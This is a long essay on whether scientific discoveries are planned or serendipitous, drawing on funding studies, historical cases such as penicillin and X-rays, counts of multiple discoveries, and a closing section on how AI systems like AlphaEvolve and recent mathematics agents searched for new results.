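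Both agencies also got the answer that suited them. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the Defense Department's work objective analysis and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it. That seems one-sided, since the preface to the Hindsight report cites the findings as a reason to keep asking for research money. According to the preface, 95% of the knowledge used in the weapons came from work the department had supported directly or indirectly, although other sponsors had paid for nearly 40% of the relevant research. But that comparison favours the department, because the other sponsors weren't trying to improve missiles.

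Neither study can give a success rate for planned or unplanned research, because both began with successes and so left out projects that produced nothing.

Hindsight's dates are more useful for learning how much the planners knew when they committed themselves. For at least three systems, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo plane, development began only after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the events showed that it wasn't. About 41% of the events for Lance came after development had started, as did about 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. Isenson's explanation was that engineers judge a new system by extrapolating from experience, and have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems. The designers of the first Polaris missile, who had a very tight schedule, avoided the problem by using surprisingly little new technology.

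The report also describes scientists who disagreed with their peers about which approach was worth pursuing. In every case the investigators sampled, the scientist who turned out to be right had left the group and found new funding. Isenson therefore wanted every field to have several sources of money. If a single office had been in charge of the plan, those scientists might not have found another funder.

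### Where NIH grants led

Tracing takes so much expert labour that neither agency could cover more than 20 cases. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) automated a related analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. They examined how often a grant for one disease or topic leads to papers about another.

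People have argued since the 1940s about whether governments should target research at chosen goals. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote in 1945 that medical discoveries often come from remote and unexpected sources. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the government to aim research at social and economic goals. The cancer researcher Harold Varmus took Bush's side when he became director of the NIH, and told critics that "research aimed in one direction frequently provides benefits in an unexpected direction".

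The NIH gives each grant about six categories on average, such as a disease or a field of research, but it does not categorize the resulting papers. Aslan and colleagues trained a program on grants' abstracts and categories, then used it to assign categories to papers based on their abstracts. They called a paper's category "unexpected" if the paper's grant didn't have that category. The data covered 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, and about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. Because some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", they also grouped similar ones into 32 clusters and counted again.

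| | Original categories | Similar categories grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, allowing for the program's errors | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Restricting the count to highly cited papers changed the results by 1.4% at most. As a check, two experts classified 38 disease grants and one paper from each by hand. They agreed that the disease had changed in 18 of the 19 pairs where the program found an unexpected disease category, and they found a change in 4 of the 19 pairs where the program had found none.

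Aslan and colleagues also looked at requests for applications, in which the NIH sets money aside for a narrowly defined area. Papers from these grants were about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than other papers to have an unexpected category, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for, although targeting might be expected to keep research closer to its topic. Papers from grants aimed at a disease had a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories in most comparisons. All these differences are small, and the researchers don't claim that the type of grant caused them.

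Most papers covered topics outside the grant's categories, but 87% kept at least one of those categories. Supporters of both Bush and Kilgore can cite these results.

### Crossing a category without being surprised

A paper can fall into a new category even when the scientist planned the work. Suppose a scientist wins a grant to study diabetes and intends from the start to look at kidney damage in her diabetic mice. If the grant's abstract doesn't emphasize kidneys, her kidney paper will count as unexpected. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using interviews and surveys to check whether findings were unexpected to the scientists.

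Scientists also write applications to suit the money available. The law professor Mark McKenna made this point in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, about an earlier study by Bhaven Sampat, one of Aslan's co-authors. Sampat found that 50 to 60% of papers from NIH grants fell outside the main disease area of the institute that paid, and that nearly half of the drugs he traced linked back to a grant for a different disease. Some of those scientists may have applied to a cancer institute because it had funds, then done the work they already planned to do. That could also be why work funded through targeted calls strays slightly more.

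Papers that credit more than one grant probably inflate the numbers too. The 1.25 million pairings involve only 715,961 different papers, so the average paper credits about 1.75 of the grants. If one grant is for diabetes and another for kidney disease, a paper on both diseases that does the work both grants proposed will count as unexpected twice.

The measure also misses some surprises. The immunologists in Dunbar's recordings discovered that getting into an organ and starting a disease there are separate mechanisms. This changed how they saw a whole class of illnesses, but a paper about it could easily have covered every category in its grant. The 70% is therefore a poor guide to how often research surprises the people doing it, and isn't even an upper limit. It does suggest that a funder who wants results on one disease will usually get some, along with many on other subjects.

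### How long funders wait

The time a funder allows may matter as much as the target. In the Hindsight study, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. A funder who judged either kind of research after five years would often have seen no use for it.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding life scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks people instead of projects, supports them for five-year terms, reviews them leniently the first time, and phases out funding gradually if it drops them. NIH grants at the time typically ran three to five years, and reviewers wanted a detailed project and were hard on failure. The economists compared Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early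 in their careers, giving more weight to those whose earlier records most resembled the investigators'.

The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, and moved into new topics more often. An increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers is what you would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

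But the investigators also got prestige, generous money and freedom to change projects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tolerating early failure. The institute may also have noticed promise that publication records didn't show. Some of the effect is probably real, though, because the investigators' work changed after their appointment in the direction the incentives favoured.

Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction*, and almost all mentioned serendipity. Several said it had come out of a failure. Researchers also changed direction for reasons that had little to do with a finding, as when institutions moved malaria researchers to COVID or collaborators brought new data or skills. Some scientists working on diseases of poor countries could not get the reagents they needed for a change they might have wanted. Many of those who changed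 course said their funding had given them some protected space. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how common each reason is, and people whose change of direction succeeded may remember it more fondly than people whose change failed. But the interviews show that a category can change because of a pandemic or a colleague, and Aslan and colleagues could not have told either cause apart from a surprising result.

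Coburn suggests that funders run an experiment in which some researchers get ordinary project grants and others get flexible funding and encouragement to follow the work wherever it leads. Assigning the grants at random among equally good applicants would avoid the main weakness of the Hughes comparison. Funders would also have to wait a decade or more before judging the results, and count the projects that came to nothing.

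## Counting serendipity, new instruments and simultaneous discovery

Grant records can show that a paper departed from the grant's topic, but not whether the findings surprised anyone. Other researchers have therefore collected discoveries and asked how many depended partly on luck. *Serendipity* is a valuable finding that nobody was looking for, made by someone able to see its value. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754 from a tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka.

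### Four types of lucky find

The sociologist Robert Merton collected stories of lucky discoveries for decades. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) compiled 118 examples from Merton's archive and later dropped eight that turned out to be simultaneous discoveries rather than lucky ones. He sorted the rest by whether the researcher had a definite problem in mind and by what the find solved.

| Type | Was there a definite search? | What did the find solve? | Example |
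|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had tried for ten years to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Pfizer was testing a drug for angina that became Viagra |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays while repeating another physicist's experiments |
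| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask whose coating held the pieces together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

The Mertonian type shows that an accident can happen while someone is following a plan. Goodyear's accident at the stove would have meant little to someone who hadn't already spent years mixing things into rubber.

It is often hard to say which type a discovery belongs to, though. Yaqub puts Ørsted in the last row, because he was heating a wire and happened to notice a needle move. But if Kipnis is right, Ørsted had put the needle there to test a hypothesis, and the discovery belongs in the first row. Yaqub did not check his stories, since he was building categories and needed only plausible examples. He also points out that a discovery's type depends on how far back one looks. Goodyear's moment at the stove looks like aimless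 tinkering until one learns about the ten years before it. So we can't use Yaqub's collection to estimate how common each type is.

### Penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from a holiday and looked through old culture plates. A mould had contaminated one of them, and the staphylococcus bacteria near it had dissolved.

This took a lot of luck. The spore probably drifted up from a laboratory on the floor below, where a colleague was growing moulds. Penicillin kills only bacteria that are growing, so the mould had to start growing before the bacteria did. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, later tried to reproduce the plate and concluded that a cool spell in London that summer had held the bacteria back.

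Fleming was also unusually likely to notice the mould. A few years earlier, he had discovered lysozyme, an enzyme in mucus and tears, after a drop from his runny nose dissolved bacteria on a plate. Yaqub thinks this made him more alert.

Sources disagree about whether anyone could have planned the discovery of penicillin. *Scientific Creativity* describes it with the quantities that Simonton used to define blindness and sets two of them to exactly zero, arguing that Fleming would never have contaminated a plate on purpose because nobody knew that moulds could kill bacteria. But according to *The virtue of innovation*, John Burdon Sanderson and Joseph Lister had both seen *Penicillium* moulds inhibit bacteria 58 years earlier, and a book with a 60-page section on such effects had just come out. Zero is therefore too low, because a well-read bacteriologist could have tested moulds deliberately,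 though he would have had no particular reason to pick this one.

Fleming published in 1929 but could not purify the substance, and used it mainly to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures. About ten years later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, planned a survey of antibacterial substances made by microorganisms. Chain came across Fleming's paper while reading for it. Their work then went in stages:

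1. Chain and Norman Heatley worked out how to extract penicillin and turn it into a crude powder.
2. On 25 May 1940 the group gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococcus bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the others were alive.
3. They turned their department into a small factory, growing mould in bedpans and specially made pots. In February 1941 they treated a policeman with a severe infection, who improved until the supply ran out and then died.
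4. Florey and Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer. A government laboratory in Illinois found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, raised the yield, and later found a more productive mould on a rotting cantaloupe. Drug companies, including Merck and Pfizer, grew it in large tanks, and by the Normandy landings in 1944 the Allies had enough for their wounded.

Chain later insisted that he and Florey had begun their work on penicillin out of scientific interest and were not thinking of a drug. From the mouse experiment onward, though, the work was ordinary goal-directed planning, with a few accidents. *The virtue of innovation* calls the discovery of corn-steep liquor's effect on yield just as serendipitous as Fleming's plate. This was serendipity of the Mertonian type, since the laboratory was looking for a way to increase the yield.

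Fleming's own discovery is harder to classify, and Yaqub does not assign it a type. In 1928 Fleming was studying how colonies of staphylococcus vary, so the discovery looks Walpolian. But he had wanted a safe way to kill bacteria since treating infected wounds in the First World War. Someone who gives more weight to that wish could call the discovery Mertonian.

### X-rays

In November 1895 Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was passing high-voltage current through a glass tube that contained very little gas and was covered with black cardboard. A screen coated with a barium compound began to glow, although it was too far away for the rays physicists already knew about to reach. He spent seven weeks finding out what the new rays could pass through, then published his results with a photograph of the bones in his wife's hand.

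Other people had missed X-rays before Röntgen discovered them. Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, made an X-ray photograph by accident in 1890, but he only realized what it was after he read about Röntgen's discovery.

| | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, 1928 | Nobody, except as Fleming's general wish | None | A contaminated plate | Accident, then recognition |
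| Penicillin, 1939–44 | Florey and Chain, then governments and companies | One stage at a time | Tiny yields | Systematic trials, and a better mould |
| X-rays, 1895 | Nobody | None | A glowing screen | An instrument and an accident |

### How often luck plays a part

*Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) collects estimates of how common serendipity is, which differ by a factor of four. When scientists wrote short accounts of their most-cited papers, 8.3% credited serendipity. In a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers the figure was 17%, and a 2012 article on cancer drugs put it as high as 33%. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis in which about 25% of discoveries relied significantly on chance.

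These studies covered different people and did not share a definition, so the spread isn't surprising. All of them also depend on what scientists chose to report. Yaqub explains how these reports could understate or overstate serendipity. Journal papers leave accidents out, and scientists may worry that admitting to luck will make them look less competent. But a proposal written to suit a funder can make an expected result look like a surprise. Ross and colleagues add that people tell stories of lucky accidents only when they end well.

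Researchers may be more willing to credit luck once they have succeeded. In interviews for *Selection Mechanisms Underlying High Impact Biomedical Research*, several highly cited scientists said they had been in the right place at the right time. They may be right, but the interviews left out other scientists who were presumably in the same place.

Classifying discoveries as either lucky or not may also be too crude. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* sorted drug discoveries by fixed criteria and found that pure luck was relatively rare. Most of the discoveries began with a chance observation, which researchers then followed up with deliberate studies, as the Oxford group did with penicillin.

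### Krauss's count of new tools

Alexander Krauss has made the largest count of lucky discoveries. His *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers over 750 major discoveries and finds a reported serendipitous moment in about one in six. According to *Redefining the scientific method*, which uses the same kind of sample, the full list has 761 discoveries, including all 533 that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022. The other 228 come from seven textbooks that rank the 100 greatest scientists.

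Krauss's main finding is that these lucky moments commonly came when somebody first used a powerful new tool. An improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph revealed a planet outside the solar system. He concludes that such luck is partly predictable, because other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discovery.

The strength of this claim depends on what he counts as a new tool. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) counts a Nobel discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recently developed and the researchers were applying it to the given problem for the first time. This rule is generous because a scientist who finds something new has usually done something with her equipment that nobody did before.

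X-rays are hard to square with the idea that a discovery follows shortly after the tool that makes it possible. *Predictable serendipity* credits them to a discharge tube. The tube was certainly necessary, but physicists had been experimenting with similar tubes for about twenty years, since the 1870s, without finding X-rays. Röntgen could have been first only by applying the tube to a new problem, and he had no such problem until the screen glowed.

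Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, similarly examines the origins of more than 350 scientific fields and finds that each depended on a new method or tool. He also finds that statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. About a quarter of the fields, such as laser physics and econometrics, are themselves methods or tools, so the main finding is true of them by definition.

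The larger problem is that both studies include only successes, chosen by prize committees and textbook writers. Nobody has counted the new tools that led to no discovery. In the 1960s, for example, the American physicist Joseph Weber built large aluminium cylinders to detect gravitational waves, and reported detecting them. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber's cylinders were as new as any tool in Krauss's lists, but they produced no discovery, so they are left out of the lists and don't count against his theory. It would also help to know how often ordinary papers use a recently developed tool, because if most do, the use of new tools in famous discoveries is only weak evidence for his theory.

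Even so, many discoveries surely need a particular instrument. Nobody could have found cells without a microscope. But Krauss's evidence is much weaker for the claim that building more tools would be a better bet than other uses of the money.

### Is building a tool a long-range plan?

If discoveries follow tools, perhaps the toolmaker is the real planner. Krauss examined the ten tools used most often in Nobel-winning discoveries and found that the inventors were mostly trying to fix a fault in an earlier tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope gave him too little information about small particles. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge, partly because the ultracentrifuge also had limits. Ernst Ruska's electron microscope avoided the limit that the wavelength of light sets on ordinary microscopes.

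This is close to means-ends analysis, where the difference to remove is the old tool's fault. The plans were also short and cheap to carry out. Krauss estimates that the first version of each of the ten cost less than $10,000 in 2025 prices, and Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 at the time.

Not every case fits. Max von Laue is on the list for X-ray diffraction, but he was asking a physics question, whether X-rays are waves and would scatter from the regular layers of atoms in a crystal. According to Krauss, Charles Townes had no specific use in mind for the forerunner of the laser when he built it.

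People who build an instrument for a specific use may still be wrong about what it will find. Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, discovered radio waves from space while looking for the source of interference on telephone links. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, says that the designers of big telescopes "invariably did not predict" what their telescopes would become known for. He therefore wants new telescopes to be flexible, and expects little from the scientific case that astronomers write to get them funded.

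A tool-builder can plan for a capability, such as seeing things ten times smaller, without planning any discovery. The builders of LIGO, however, did plan for a discovery, because Einstein's theory predicted what they should look for and how faint it would be. Most of the tools on Krauss's list were general-purpose, and their inventors could not have predicted the Nobel-winning discoveries that other people would make with them.

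### The same discovery by different people

Galileo in Italy, Thomas Harriot in England, and Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner in Germany all saw sunspots through telescopes within about three years of the instrument's invention in 1608. This is a *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time.

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases of simultaneous discovery, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that because there have always been able people, an invention is more or less inevitable once a culture has the earlier inventions it depends on.

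Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiples are the rule and that discoveries made only once, or *singletons*, need explaining. One of his arguments was that many apparent singletons are multiples, because scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them to a result usually drop the work without publishing. Another was that scientists rush to publish, as if they expect rivals. He also found that great scientists were involved in many multiples, and counted at least 32 for the physicist Lord Kelvin alone. The first argument is plausible, but it makes Merton's claim hard to refute, since any singleton might have had a rival who never published.

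Dean Simonton, who also redefined Campbell's idea of blindness, thinks chance explains the pattern better than inevitability does. Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of making a given discovery. If an average of μ people make each possible discovery, the probability that exactly j people make it is given by the *Poisson formula*:

P(j) = μʲ × e^(−μ) / j!

For example, if 100 scientists each have a 1 in 100 chance, μ is 1. The probability that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−1), or 0.368. The probability that exactly two people make it is 0.368 / 2, or 0.184. In 1963 the historian Derek Price compared the results for 1,000 possible discoveries with 264 multiples that Merton had collected with Elinor Barber:

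| People who made the discovery | Formula, μ = 1, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton and Barber's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good for discoveries made by up to four people and poor for those made by more. Simonton's own list of 579 multiples, which includes 449 pairs and 104 triplets, fits a slightly lower average of about 0.7.

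These numbers fit poorly with the view that discoveries are inevitable. Pairs are by far the most common multiples, but if μ were 5, so that hardly any discovery could be missed, there would be about twice as many fivefold discoveries as pairs. With μ at 1, more than a third of the possible discoveries go unmade, at least for now, and only 42% of those made are multiples.

Merton's view is easier to defend if we count people instead of discoveries. The table's 1,000 possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, which makes 1,000 discoverers. Of these, 368 were the only ones to make their discovery, and 632 shared it with at least one rival. So most discoverers would have found that somebody else had made the same discovery, even though most of the discoveries that were made had only one discoverer.

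But the formula depends on a guess about the rows that nobody can observe. Historians can't count the discoveries that nobody made, and lists of multiples leave out singletons. The formula also wrongly assumes that every discovery is equally difficult and that scientists don't hear about one another's work. News of a discovery stops other people from making it independently, so pairs might dominate the count only because news travels fast.

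### What counts as the same discovery

Any count of simultaneous discoveries depends on how narrowly one describes each discovery. Many people can be credited with inventing the steamboat, but only one with putting a particular engine in a particular hull. In a 1959 essay, Kuhn found that twelve people with a claim to the idea of energy conservation in the 1830s and 1840s had not really said the same thing. Some studied engines, others studied animal heat, and historians recognized a common idea only afterwards.

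Scientists also have an interest in whether two discoveries count as the same. A scientist who comes second will say that her discovery was the same, and the one who came first may agree only if that settles the credit in his favour. Yaqub cites the sociologist Susan Cozzens's suggestion that multiple discoveries may partly result from how scientists resolve such disputes.

The phrase "at about the same time" is loose too. In Merton and Barber's collection, only about a fifth of the multiples happened within a year of each other, and about a third were spread over ten years or more. Two discoveries a decade apart may have little to do with the state of the field at a single moment.

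Many of the cases still count as simultaneous discoveries despite these objections. Darwin and Wallace agreed that they had found the same theory, and both credited Malthus. The observers of sunspots were plainly looking at the same spots. Removing one person would not have changed much in cases like these, which suggests that the state of the field mattered more than any one person's plan.

The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* resists the conclusion, which some people draw, that such a discovery was "in the air". It argues that established experts tend to stay close to what they know, so it is no coincidence when an unknown scientist opens up a new area. But other unknown scientists may be working toward the same discovery.

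Multiples are also consistent with planning. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in February 1876. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once, and both saw that the same methods might carry speech. If many capable planners start with the same facts and the same goal, several will probably reach it at about the same time. People tinkering with the same new instrument will also produce multiples, as early users of the telescope did.

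To tell these apart, one would have to check whether the discoverers in each multiple were searching for it beforehand. Yaqub's first question, whether there was a definite search, could be used for this. If most multiples came from people with the same goal, that would be evidence for planning within a shared problem space. If most came from people with the same equipment but different goals, that would support Krauss's view.

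### When scientists do their best work

In 2016 Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied the publication records of nearly 2,900 physicists, among other scientists. For each person, they found the paper that was cited most in its first ten years. It was equally likely to be any of that person's papers, from the first published to the last.

Physicists tend to produce their most-cited paper fairly early because they publish more papers then. Suppose a physicist publishes 60 papers in thirty years, 30 of them in the first ten. Each paper is equally likely to be her most cited, so there is a 50% chance that it was one of the first 30. Sinatra told Singer (2017), in *Predicting discoveries*, that scientists can succeed at any point "as long as they keep producing".

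Sinatra and colleagues modeled a paper's citations as Q × p. Here p is luck, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and Q is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout her career. If two scientists with Qs of 2 and 6 each publish a paper with a p of 10, the papers will get 20 and 60 citations.

If scientists became much better at planning with experience, Q should rise. If many of them spent their careers working toward one distant goal, their best papers should come late. Neither happens on average, which is some evidence that long plans are unusual in physics. But a few careers like Wiles's would barely affect an average of thousands. Citations are also an imperfect measure of discovery. Singer reports Sinatra's point that visibility brings citations, which bring more visibility, so a high Q could reflect reputation as well as skill.

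In 2018, however, Lu Liu, Dashun Wang and colleagues (not the Liu and colleagues who reviewed incubation) found that a scientist's most-cited papers tend to come close together. Most scientists had one of these *hot streaks*, which lasted about four years and could start at any point in the career.

In 2021 Liu and Wang's group studied what came before a streak in the careers of about 20,000 scientists, along with artists and film directors. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics by shared references. They called a period *exploration* if the scientist worked on more varied topics than usual, and *exploitation* if she concentrated on fewer. Streaks were more likely than expected when exploitation followed exploration, and less likely when either occurred alone.

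One would expect this if scientists try many things without much of a plan, find one that works and then pursue it deliberately. Florey and Chain did something similar when they planned a survey and ended up with a drug programme. But the data can't show that switching from exploration to exploitation causes a streak. The streak may come first, since a scientist who has just had a great success will naturally write more papers on the same subject.

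## How AI systems that produce new results search

Researchers can repeat an AI system's search, unlike Fleming's discovery of penicillin in 1928. They can give the system the same problem several times, count the failures and sometimes read a record of what it tried. Most of the systems that produced new results in 2025 and 2026 use *language models*, programs trained first to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and then to solve problems. The companies that own the strongest models publish much more about their results than about how the models searched for them.

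### Propose, test, select

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A person writes a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate automatically.
2. The system picks an earlier candidate from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and shows them to a language model.
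3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it.
5. It stores the promising programs, keeping some that score lower but differ from the rest, for much the same reason as novelty search. Then it returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices using 7 multiplications instead of the ordinary 8. Because a 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller matrices, his method can be applied twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

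This is close to Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. Neither the model nor its makers can predict which change will score well, so the system has to test them all. But the DeepMind team found that the system did worse with only a small, weaker language model, which suggests that the stronger model's proposals draw on useful knowledge. It also did worse when the model was always prompted with the original program instead of the improved ones, so keeping what worked matters too. In Simonton's terms, the proposals are partly sighted. Measuring how sighted they are would require knowing how many random edits it would take to get the same improvement.

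The person who writes the scoring program has the goal, and the system commits to one edit at a time. The system depends on a score that rises as candidates get better, and most scientific questions have no such score.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks on a website. In August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tried five models on these problems.

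Each model worked as an *agent*, running commands and acting on the results without a person guiding it. It had a text editor, mathematical software, a to-do list, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it could hand work to copies of itself. It had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It kept trying until a separate checker accepted its proof or it had used up $300 or 72 hours.

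OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then reran Astra with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
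| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Some attempts may have failed at writing a proof in Lean, which can be harder than finding one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

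Astra's search varied between attempts at Problem 126, which concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs taken from any n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that there must be at least about log n of these primes, and Erdős asked for a proof that the number grows faster than log n. Working toward this goal on different days, Astra found three different proofs, which show that the number grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and, in the strongest result, n^(1/2).

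Problem 548, which dates from 1962, is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every possible tree on k points, provided n is at least k. Astra's proof, in outline, runs as follows:

1. List the points in some order, and look for later points in the list that are joined to the first one. Count every such case over all possible orders. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
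2. Show that this total is at most C + (k − 2)n!, where C counts the cases in which the list, up to that later point, contains the tree with the first point as its root.
3. If the graph doesn't contain the tree, C is zero, so 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

So a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. As with Perelman's entropy, the hard part was thinking of the right quantity. Only one attempt in three found it, and nobody could have predicted which one. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant, but warns that mathematicians need time to work out how much in the five solutions is new.

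It is less clear how far ahead Astra planned. Adamczewski and Bloom report that adding the to-do list and the helpers to a basic agent made no difference to its accuracy in an earlier test on other conjectures. The agents may still have planned, since a model can plan in its written reasoning. Epoch has published transcripts of some attempts, which record the model's reasoning and the code it ran. Researchers could code these transcripts as Baker coded the immunologists' meetings, noting each subgoal the agent set and whether the agent reached it.

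### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. Most followed one fixed procedure, which was usually a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

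If that is right, people did not steer most of these searches once they had begun. But two of the most striking results, the work on the Riemann zeta function and the proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the fixed procedure.

372 is about 9% of 4,000, but this isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the manuscripts it thought significant enough, and a family can include several results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Bloom's list is more useful here because he fixed it in August. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Solving a quarter in two months is remarkable for problems of that standard, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its model tried the other 51.

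Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but worries about the proofs that have no Lean version.

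A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right, or even that it describes the same argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the paper doesn't show how the model reached the one that the computer checked.

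On 26 October OpenAI also announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, twenty months after Wang and Zahl proved it in three dimensions. OpenAI published the model's output, so specialists can find out whether the proof extends Wang and Zahl's method or uses a different one.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, which makes an AI system's results hard to judge. Psychologists' puzzles avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the answer. Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) turned Wason's number task into a test for language models, the Wason Inductive Logic Test, which has many hidden rules instead of one. The best model identified 28% of the rules. Some models were better at choosing informative sets of numbers to test, and others at working out the rule from the answers. This resembles Dunbar and Klahr's division between searching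 for experiments and searching for hypotheses.

In an earlier study, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), Qiu, Jiang and colleagues gave models the examples and asked only for the rule. The models were good at proposing rules when a separate program tested the proposals and reported the errors, but they often failed to apply their own rules correctly. Both studies used models that are far out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Still, the 2023 study helps explain why AlphaEvolve leaves the testing to a separate program.

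### Who chose the problem

In nearly all of these cases a person chose the question. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes *execution-level* tasks, in which a system pursues a goal that people have set, from *agenda-setting* tasks, in which it helps decide what to pursue. Khosrowi describes several agenda-setting systems in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*.

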